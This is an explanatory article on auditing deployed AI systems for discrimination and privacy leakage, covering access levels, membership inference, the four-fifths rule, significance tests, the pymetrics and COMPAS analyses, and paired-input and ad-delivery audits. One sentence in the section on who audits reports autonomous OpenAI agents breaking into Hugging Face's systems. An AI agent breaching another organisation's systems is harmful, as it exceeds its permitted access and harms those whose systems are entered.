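# Auditing deployed AI systems for discrimination and privacy leakage: methods, standards and what the results establish

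## What is an audit of a deployed AI system?

An audit of a deployed AI system is a structured test of finished or in-use software against a stated claim or rule. The software may rank job applicants, score borrowers, predict which defendants will reoffend or answer questions in a chat window. The claim may come from the maker, for instance that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and the rule may come from a statute or a regulator. This is called an ex-post audit because it takes place after the system is built, and the organisation whose system is tested is called the auditee. Auditors look for harms such as discrimination, where a system treats groups of people unequally, and privacy leakage, where a system reveals data about the people whose records were used to train it.

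In practice people use the word "audit" more loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy's *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) found that it has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm, from reverse engineering to ordinary accuracy tests. *Examining the Black Box*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, traces the confusion to two older meanings. In social science an audit study is a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as whether employers answer white applicants more often than equally qualified black ones. In accounting an audit is a broad inspection of an organisation against a set of rules. The institute calls the AI version of the first a bias audit and that of the second a regulatory inspection.

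### Audits, pre-release tests and impact assessments

Before release, developers usually score a model on a benchmark or on data they held back from training. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that these scores give a narrow view of how a system behaves after release. A deployed system often connects several models to data feeds and human users, and the population it serves can become different from the one in the training data. A manufacturer can also tune a product to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

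An audit's results also depend on the settings used. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition product on members of the US Congress, it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default of 80%. Vecchione and colleagues, who recount the exchange, conclude that audits are most useful when they measure bias under the conditions in which people actually use a system.

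An impact assessment is broader than an audit and covers a system's effects on people and society, whether or not any rule forbids them. Canada's government requires one from officials whose programmes use automated decisions. They fill in an online questionnaire, and their answers determine the level of risk and the further duties that apply. Assessors can also measure effects after a system is adopted. In 2018 Stanford researchers compared outcomes for children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, before and after the county's child welfare office adopted a computed risk score. They evaluated the score together with everything the county changed around it, whereas an auditor would have tested the score itself against a stated standard.

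### Who audits

The audited company's own staff can see the most, including the training data and the code that builds the model, but they are judging their employer's product. A paid outside auditor typically gets partial access under agreed conditions. Academic researchers, journalists and campaign groups usually have no more access than a customer, but they can start without the company's approval. A regulator may have legal powers to demand documents or logs.

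*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) instead classifies audits by whether the developer consents. Some auditors collaborate with the developer, while others work adversarially, without the underlying data, the model's parameters or its documentation. Developers can place tight conditions on collaboration. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only external investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

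Regulators sometimes audit companies by consent as well. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited several makers of AI recruitment tools with their agreement. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in whole or in part (ICO, 2024).

### Four kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. In the *Gender Shades* study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent photographs of people with a wide range of skin types to face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and compared the gender each service returned with the label on the photograph. The services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. How much black-box access limits an audit is disputed.

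Some audits examine records of the decisions a system has already made about real people. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, and reported racial disparities in its false positives, the people it marked as likely to reoffend who then did not. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk regardless of the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analysts can reach opposite verdicts from the same data when nobody has settled beforehand which standard applies.

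White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internals. An early example of such disclosure, from before modern AI, involved SABRE, a reservation system that American Airlines ran and travel agents across the United States used. American arranged the search results to favour its own flights. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered the operators of such systems to give anyone who asked the criteria for ordering flights and the weight of each criterion. The counterparts in a neural network are millions or billions of numerical weights and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, which are much harder to read than a list of criteria. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) doubted that reading code would establish much even for ordinary software, since harmful discrimination may arise only when a program runs on particular data.

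**Documents and staff interviews.** Some questions concern the organisation around the model. DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from a forum of British regulators, gives the example, quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, of an audit of a platform's hate speech controls. The auditor could read the moderation policy, compare its definition of hate speech with the legal one, and assess whether enough humans review the system's errors. An inspector can also put such questions directly to developers and users. Many of the ICO's findings on recruitment tools concern issues of this kind. According to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment*, which summarises the ICO's audits from August 2023 to May 2024, some tools collected far more personal data than they needed, and some inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names.

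### The two harms

Discrimination takes two forms. Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination in British and European usage, means treating someone worse because of a legally protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, is the unequal effect of a rule that looks neutral. For example, a lender's model with no field for race may still reject creditworthy minority applicants because it was trained on records from a time when lenders refused to serve their neighbourhoods.

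Deleting a protected trait from the data does little to show that a system treats groups equally, since other fields can stand in for the trait. Equal outcomes do not prove equal treatment either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the group's overall success rate looks normal even though its members face a different decision rule from everyone else. An auditor might test for unequal treatment by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a name, and for unequal effects by comparing success rates across groups.

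Privacy leakage stems from memorisation, a model's retention of details of individual training records. Models often behave slightly differently on records they were trained on than on new ones, for instance by giving more confident answers. In membership inference, an attacker exploits this difference to work out whether a given record was in the training data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes several such attacks. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model's output to infer a sensitive field. Generative models are also open to extraction, the recovery of training data itself.

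Learning that someone's record was in a model's training data can reveal sensitive information about them. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease, where knowing that a patient's record was included reveals the diagnosis. They define leakage as what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the same population. Under this definition, a model that learns a true correlation between people's visible features and a genetic predisposition does not leak data just because someone can use it to guess at the genes of a stranger who was not in the training data. Shokri and colleagues note that no developer of a useful model can prevent such guesses.

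### Where the methods come from

Discrimination audits grew out of the work of human testers. American civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of discrimination together in the 1940s and 1950s, and in the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large studies in which testers of different races looked for homes. Two testers always differ in more than race, so researchers turned to written applications. In a 2003 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varied the names, and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

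*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) applied the same idea to an automated system. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were given mostly to black or mostly to white babies, then searched for each on google.com and reuters.com in the autumn of 2012. Many searches brought up advertisements from Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records. On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of the company's advertisements for black-identifying names and 48% of those for white-identifying names. These advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name. Sweeney's own name produced one, although the company's database had no arrest record for her. The study did not establish why the rates differed. The company said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last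 names, and Sweeney asked whether Google's technology was exposing a bias already present in society.

A year later Sandvig and colleagues described five methods. A researcher can read the code, survey ordinary users about what they see, send automated requests (a scraping audit), create fake accounts (a sock puppet audit) or recruit people to act as testers (a crowdsourced audit). They thought the last was the most promising. They also noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much, whereas an audit of a search engine targets one company, which has strong reason to fight back.

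Privacy audits have a separate ancestry, in genetics. Geneticists used to assume that nobody could pick out an individual from pooled data, such as the share of a study's participants who carry each genetic variant. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed otherwise. For each of some 500,000 points at which human DNA commonly varies, they computed

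D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the frequency of a variant in one person (0, 0.5 or 1), P its frequency in a reference population and M its frequency in the mixture. If the person's DNA is in the mixture, it pulls M slightly towards Y, and D tends to come out above zero. The pull at any one point is tiny. A person with Y = 1, in a population where P = 0.500 and a mixture where M = 0.501, contributes a D of 0.001. But the test divides the average D by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so half a million faint signals add up to a clear one. The group detected people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

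Shokri and colleagues tested whether someone with only black-box access to a model could tell if a record was in its training data. They built "shadow" models that imitated the target and whose training data they knew. They used these to train a classifier to distinguish a model's answers on its training records from its answers on other records. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models built by Google's cloud service and 74% against models built by Amazon's, each trained on 10,000 retail records. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was above 70%.

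### What a result can support

An auditor may conclude that a harm exists. Sweeney could conclude this because chance would produce a difference as large as the one she found less than once in a thousand times. The equivalent evidence in a privacy audit is an attack that identifies training records more often than guessing would.

A claim about the size of a harm needs more evidence, because the measured size depends on what the auditor sampled. Sweeney measured the gap of 12 percentage points for one advertiser on one website in one month. On google.com, a broader count that included the word "criminal" gave figures of 92% and 80%.

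Some results show only that a harm is above or below a certain bound. Every test has a detection limit, the smallest disparity or leakage it could reliably have found, and a clean result does not rule out smaller harms. With 100 advertisements in each group, a true difference of 60% against 48% would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about four times in ten. An auditor who found nothing in a sample of that size could rule out only a very large gap. Ferrara calls the region below the limit a "no-power zone", and it grows as auditors split the data into smaller groups, such as older black women. For privacy, a successful attack shows that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. An upper bound on leakage has to come from another source, such as differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's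 data can change what a process releases.

Finally, an auditor may report that a system met a rule. This claim covers only what the rule tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a system that passes a test for gender bias may still discriminate in other ways. Similarly, a result below a rule's threshold is a breach only if the rule applies. Sweeney divided the share of neutral advertisements for black-identifying names (40%) by the share for white-identifying names (52%). The result, 77%, is below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact in hiring, but it does not establish a breach because the rule covers employment and Sweeney measured advertisements.

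## How are records of real decisions tested for discrimination?

US federal agencies wrote the four-fifths rule for employers' records of who applied for a job and who got through. An auditor with such records starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome, which may be a job, an interview or a "recommend" from screening software. Dividing the group's rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio:

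impact ratio = s₁ / s₂

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group in question and s₂ is the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer interviews 30% of its Black applicants and 50% of its white applicants, the ratio s₁/s₂ for Black applicants is 0.6.

The rule dates from August 1978, when four agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, now in the Code of Federal Regulations. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a higher ratio as no such evidence, with exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged applicants from one group. The agencies may also disregard a larger gap if it is based on small numbers and could easily be due to chance.

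The guidelines may soon be rescinded. The Justice Department concluded in an opinion of 9 June 2026 that they are unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can still use the rule's arithmetic even if the guidelines are rescinded.

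### Size and significance

Suppose an employer has 20 applicants from each of two groups and selects ten from the first and seven from the second. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold, but selecting three more applicants from the second group would have made the rates equal.

Auditors commonly use the pooled two-proportion z-test to judge whether luck could plausibly explain a difference in selection rates between two groups. They assume that both groups had the same probability of selection, estimate that probability (p) by combining the groups, and calculate how many standard errors separate the two observed rates. A standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by luck.

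p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The numbers of applicants in the two groups are n₁ and n₂. If the groups had the same chance, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so 1.96 is the usual cut-off. In the example, p is 17/40, or 0.425, and the standard error is about 0.156. The rates differ by 0.15, so z is only about 0.96. With 100 applicants in each group, the same rates of 50% and 35% would give a z of about 2.1.

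A difference can also be statistically significant but small. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 48% give a z of 2.8, but their ratio is 0.96, which few people would call a substantial disparity. Auditors therefore usually ask for both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96.

Requiring both makes disparities hard to detect in a small sample. If the employer with 20 applicants per group selects ten from the first, z passes 1.96 only if it selects four or fewer from the second, a ratio of 0.4 or less. Ferrara argues that auditors should stop comparing single ratios with a fixed threshold, because doing so produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. He proposes using a Wald test, a close relative of the z-test, for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. His method also gives a detection limit for each group size.

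### Why the auditor has to look at each job

Pooling decisions across jobs can hide disparities within each job. Suppose a company uses one screening tool for two jobs. In job A the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from group X and 50 of 100 from group Y. In job B it selects 70 of 100 from X and 50 of 100 from Y. Across both jobs it selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.0 and z is zero. Yet the ratio for group X is 0.6 in job A, the ratio for group Y is 0.71 in job B, and z is about 2.9 in each job. Group X's higher selection rate in job B does not help a member of that group who wants job A. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance.

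Pooling jobs can also create a disparity where no single job has one. Suppose 20% of applicants from each group are selected for job C and 60% for job D. If group X sends 80 applications to C and 20 to D, and group Y does the reverse, X gets 28 selections from 100 applications and Y gets 52. The ratio of their pooled selection rates is then 0.54.

Under the 1978 guidelines, the agencies look first at the whole selection process for each job. They usually examine a single stage, such as a screening test, only if the whole process has an adverse impact. A vendor's records typically cover one stage of hiring for many employers, so an auditor who has only those records can split them by job but cannot see the outcome of the whole process.

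### Four million applications through one vendor

The largest test of this kind is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The data agreement allowed pymetrics to have confidential information removed from the paper but not to veto it.

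For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already doing the job from that of random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the employers' final decisions. They count the applications that were not recommended as rejections because a position drew 2,404 applications on average, more than recruiters could have read.

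When all positions were pooled, every group passed the four-fifths rule. Each position was then tested separately, and it counted as showing a disparity only if the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the z statistic was significant. Positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race were excluded, which left 772 positions for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants, about half of the total or less.

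| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction accounts for the number of tests. If all 772 models were fair, a 5% test would still produce about 39 significant gaps on average, in one direction or the other. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 100 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0005, the tenth smallest below 0.005, and so on up to 0.05 for the hundredth. The procedure keeps every result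 up to the last one that meets its limit, so that on average no more than about 5% of the results it keeps are false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose which employers to investigate.

The affected positions were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. (The Stanford summary gives these figures as shares of applicants, but 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position.) If every group had been recommended at the rate of each position's most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone through. Disparities by sex were much rarer. After correction, 1.75% of positions had an adverse impact on women and 0.1% on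 men.

Race is unknown for about 60% of applicants, who either gave no answer or were never asked, since employers decide whether pymetrics may collect the information. The researchers did not try to estimate race, and the data held no names to estimate it from. They expect the missing answers to make their totals too low, because some affected applicants go uncounted and many positions had too few answers to test. That inference is fair, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who state their race fare differently from those who do not.

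Comparing each group with the group that had the highest rate could also exaggerate the problem slightly, because the highest rate at any one position is partly due to chance. But chance would also produce findings against white and Hispanic applicants, and only ten of those remained after correction.

### Why earlier checks of the same company found nothing wrong

Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of selection rates for many demographic groups, reporting only pooled results, and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues got much the same figures when they pooled the data, so the two teams disagree mainly about the proper unit of analysis. Auditors in New York City face the same choice, and the city's official guidance on bias audits appears to merge data across positions and employers.

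Outside academics had also audited pymetrics, with funding from the company. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, and four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics staff. According to *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, the academics tested the claim that pymetrics checks candidate models against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrains them where necessary. They inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact.

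The two studies' findings are compatible because Wilson and colleagues checked a step in how the company built its models, whereas Bommasani and colleagues examined what 555 models did once real people applied. A model can pass a discrimination test on development data and still fail one on the applicants for a particular job. Because Bommasani and colleagues could not see the development process, they could not determine where the disparities came from or whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

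### People rejected everywhere

If many companies use one vendor, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Records that link each person's applications across employers allow a test for this, which doesn't involve protected traits. Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with about 3% expected if the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got none, though this group included only 522 people.

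Part of the explanation is that applicants' game results stay on file for 330 days and 42 models served more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions an applicant might plausibly have applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every position below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

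It is less certain how much of the repeated rejection the vendor caused. Some applicants may be weaker, and employers using separate methods would also tend to reject them. The researchers compared their results with an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies, in which rejections looked independent. But those résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, so few belonged to weak candidates whom every employer would reject. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality and that this limits their finding about repeated rejection. The finding of adverse impact is unaffected because it does not depend on who was qualified.

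### Taking qualifications into account

Employers accused of adverse impact often reply that the groups differed in relevant qualifications. An auditor can examine that claim by comparing people with the same qualifications. Ferrara describes CONDOR, a method for auditing rankings when the auditor can see the inputs and the final order but not the scoring formula. It removes the part of both the ranking and the protected trait that legitimate features can predict, then measures whether the remainders are associated. An association suggests that equally qualified people from different groups are ranked differently.

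The result then depends on which features count as legitimate. If an employer rewards an unbroken career history and women more often take time out to raise children, an auditor who adjusts for career breaks will find a smaller gap between men and women, or none. The adjustment may be right, or it may hide discrimination the audit was meant to find, and no statistical test can determine which.

### Error rates and the COMPAS dispute

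Another approach compares decisions with what happened afterwards. In a 2016 analysis, ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced a new criminal charge within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that they would.

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate). Among people who did reoffend, it had marked 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk (the false negative rate). COMPAS therefore failed the standard that Ferrara and others call equalised odds, which requires groups to have the same true positive and false positive rates.

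The developer, Northpointe, relied on calibration. A related measure, precision, also supports its case. Of the defendants COMPAS marked as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. By this measure the tool treated the two groups about equally, and if anything a higher-risk label slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

Both sets of figures are correct and come from the same records. By ProPublica's measure, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. When base rates of reoffending differ, an imperfect tool cannot perform equally for both groups on every measure. For example, consider two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 400 in the second. Suppose that in both groups a tool flags 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

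- In the first group it correctly flags 300 people. For these to be 60% of all those flagged, it must flag 500, so 200 are flagged wrongly. That is 40% of the 500 who did not reoffend.
- In the second group it correctly flags 240 and must flag 400, so 160 are flagged wrongly. That is 27% of the 600 who did not reoffend.

The general relation is

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

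where b is the base rate. If two groups share the same precision and the same true positive rate but not the same b, their false positive rates must differ. The only way out is a tool that makes no false positives at all. A developer could equalise the false positive rates by using a stricter cut-off for one group, but then one of the other measures would move apart, and people with the same score would get different labels because of their race.

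The arithmetic does not vindicate COMPAS. It rules out perfect equality on all three measures but does not determine how large the gap must be, and a more accurate tool would make fewer mistakes in both groups. It also does not establish which error a court should treat as more serious. A defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate, since a high score may keep them in jail before trial. An auditor therefore has to justify the choice of measure.

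Calibration can also miss discrimination. Suppose half the borrowers in a neighbourhood repay 90% of the time, the other half repay 30% of the time, and a lender could tell them apart by income. If the lender ignores income and gives everyone there a score of 60%, the average repayment rate, its scores are perfectly calibrated. But if it lends only to people who score above 80%, it turns away every reliable borrower in the area. Where most of those borrowers belong to one racial group, this can have the same effect as the old practice of refusing loans to whole districts.

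### Outcome tests

Sometimes the auditor knows outcomes only for people who were accepted. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have, so nobody can calculate how many good applicants it turned away. An outcome test tries to avoid this problem by comparing only the accepted applicants. If a bank demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black applicants it accepts should repay more often than the white applicants it accepts.

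The outcome test can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists. Suppose group X has 100 applicants with an 82% chance of repaying and 100 with a 90% chance, while group Y has 100 with an 82% chance and 100 with a 98% chance. A bank that accepts everyone above 80% applies the same standard to both groups and accepts all 400 applicants. But borrowers from X repay 86% of the time and those from Y 90%, so the test would wrongly suggest that the bank had been too lenient with X.

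Now suppose the bank requires an 85% chance of repayment from group X but still only 80% from Y. It rejects 100 people from X while accepting 100 equally reliable people from Y, which is discrimination. The borrowers it accepts from X now repay 90% of the time, the same rate as those from Y, so the outcome test doesn't detect the discrimination.

Comparing groups' average repayment rates can mislead because of what economists call the problem of infra-marginality. A bank's standard shows in how it treats people close to the cut-off, but the average also includes everyone who cleared it comfortably, and groups can differ in how many such people they have. Error rates have the same problem. If more people in one group score just above the cut-off, more of them will be false positives, even when the cut-off is the same for everyone and the scores are accurate. An auditor who can see individual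 scores can reduce the problem by comparing only people near the cut-off, provided that a given score means the same thing in both groups.

### When the records are biased

Error-rate and outcome tests both assume the recorded outcome is the truth. COMPAS was tested against new criminal charges, which depend on whom the police stop and prosecutors charge, as well as on who commits crimes.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another offence, and that the police catch 300 of them in group X and 200 in group Y. A tool that predicted these records perfectly would flag 300 people in X and 200 in Y. Measured against the records, it would make no errors in either group, and so would pass every test described above. But the groups reoffended at the same rate, and the tool would flag 75% of reoffenders in X and only 50% in Y. Collecting more records of the same kind would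 not help, because they would contain the same bias.

Hiring data have a similar weakness. The pymetrics models learned to distinguish an employer's existing staff from other people, and the employer chose which staff to use as examples. If its past hiring had favoured one group, and the groups tended to play the games differently, a model could learn to score that group higher and still look accurate when tested against the same staff. Bommasani and colleagues compared selection rates, which can be calculated without those examples, so they could find disparities that such an accuracy test would have missed.

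## How are matched inputs used to test for discrimination?

In a matched-input test, an auditor sends a system inputs that differ only in a signal of a protected trait, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. Because the inputs are otherwise identical, any difference in the outputs is caused by the signal. The auditor can invent the applicants, so the test doesn't rely on biased records or require knowing who was qualified or who later repaid a loan. The test can detect unequal treatment but not unequal effects.

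Social scientists call this method a correspondence study when they use it on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* that résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The gap was about 3.2 percentage points, since only about 6.5% of the résumés with Black-sounding names drew a callback. A better résumé also increased callbacks more for applicants with white-sounding names.

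*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, reports the 108-company experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points. Each company received about 770 applications on average, enough to compare companies, and the racial gap varied between them with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Men and women fared about equally on average because companies that favoured men offset companies that favoured women, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

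### Building the test

The auditor first chooses a signal of group membership. Most auditors use names, which they take from birth records or from lists that other researchers have tested on people. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, added titles, pronouns and a line about memberships and languages, then checked whether four language models could identify the intended group. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time. For most of the rest, they answered that they could not tell. This check matters most when a test finds no discrimination, because a signal that the system does not pick up cannot change its output.

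The auditor then makes the rest of each pair identical, which is harder when the signal is more than a name. Keita and colleagues described the women in their résumés with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive", so they needed a second experiment to separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, title and pronouns.

Names also have to be spread evenly or at random across strong and weak résumés. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), Black-named applicants appeared to do worse by 0.32 when the instructions were reworded for a subset of tests, but their applications in that subset were weaker. Comparing results for the same applications reduced the effect of the rewording to 0.01.

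Finally, the auditor sends the inputs under fixed settings. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each language model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Otherwise a model might answer differently when given the same résumé twice, and the auditor could mistake that for an effect of the name.

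### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of résumés to a screening tool, each pair with one white-sounding and one Black-sounding name.

| | Black-named résumé accepted | Black-named résumé rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named résumé accepted | 560 | 40 |
| White-named résumé rejected | 20 | 380 |

The tool accepts 600 of the white-named résumés and 580 of the Black-named ones. In 940 pairs the name made no difference, so the whole gap comes from the other 60, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If b is the number in which only the white-named résumé succeeded, c the number in which only the Black-named one did, and n the total number of pairs, then

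gap = (b − c) / n = (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points

McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues also used, checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 60 ≈ 6.0

Chance would push this figure above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the gap is significant. An approximate 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

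which gives 2 ± 1.5, or 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

If the auditor had sent the white and Black names with two unrelated sets of 1,000 résumés and got the same two acceptance rates, an ordinary z-test would give a z-statistic of about 0.9, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Pairing removes the variation between strong and weak résumés, so the test can detect smaller differences.

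The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each job posting, and a tool's answers about the same job tend to be alike. They therefore drew whole postings at random from their data 2,000 times, recalculated the gap each time, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

### Simulated users

Social networks and search engines respond to a user's profile and past behavior rather than to an application form, so auditors create accounts or browsers that behave alike but differ in one profile setting. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduced AdFisher, a program that does this. It set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to male in some browsers and female in others, sent them all to employment websites, and recorded the advertisements they then received.

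Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on part of the data to guess each browser's gender setting from its advertisements, and used the rest to test whether the advertisements really differed by gender setting. They did not choose in advance which advertisements to compare. Browsers set to "male" more often received advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not determine whether Google or the advertiser was responsible.

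Simulated users usually follow a script, which makes them unlike real people. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model decide what each account would do. They ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, using 14 written personas with different backgrounds and politics. The 80 accounts for each persona had the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. Any average difference between their feeds was therefore due to X's response to that detail.

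On average across all personas, the changes had little effect. Within single personas, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, and they differed in direction. X therefore probably responds to these details, but about half of the individual effects are likely due to chance. Each persona also had only about 20 accounts in each condition.

### Paired advertisements

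If mostly men see a job advertisement, the advertiser may have targeted men or the platform may have selected them. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) separated these explanations on Facebook by running different advertisements at the same time with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy.

Facebook holds an auction each time it has ad space to fill, and the winner depends on the bid and on Facebook's prediction of how the user will respond. The paired advertisements competed for the same people at the same time, so rival bidders and differences in when men and women were online affected both equally. Only the content differed, so if the advertisements still reached different groups, the cause was how Facebook's system handled that content.

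The ads being compared need equal budgets because budget alone can change who sees an ad. Ali and colleagues found that the same ad's audience was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one. This is probably because advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a low bidder loses more of the auctions to show them ads.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job on Facebook, using the same budget and targeting for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The skew was present from the start, so users' reactions did not explain it. In a separate experiment, the team made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the ads targeted all US users, those with hidden images meant to appeal to men reached an audience that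 was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for images meant to appeal to women. Facebook's software had evidently classified the images automatically.

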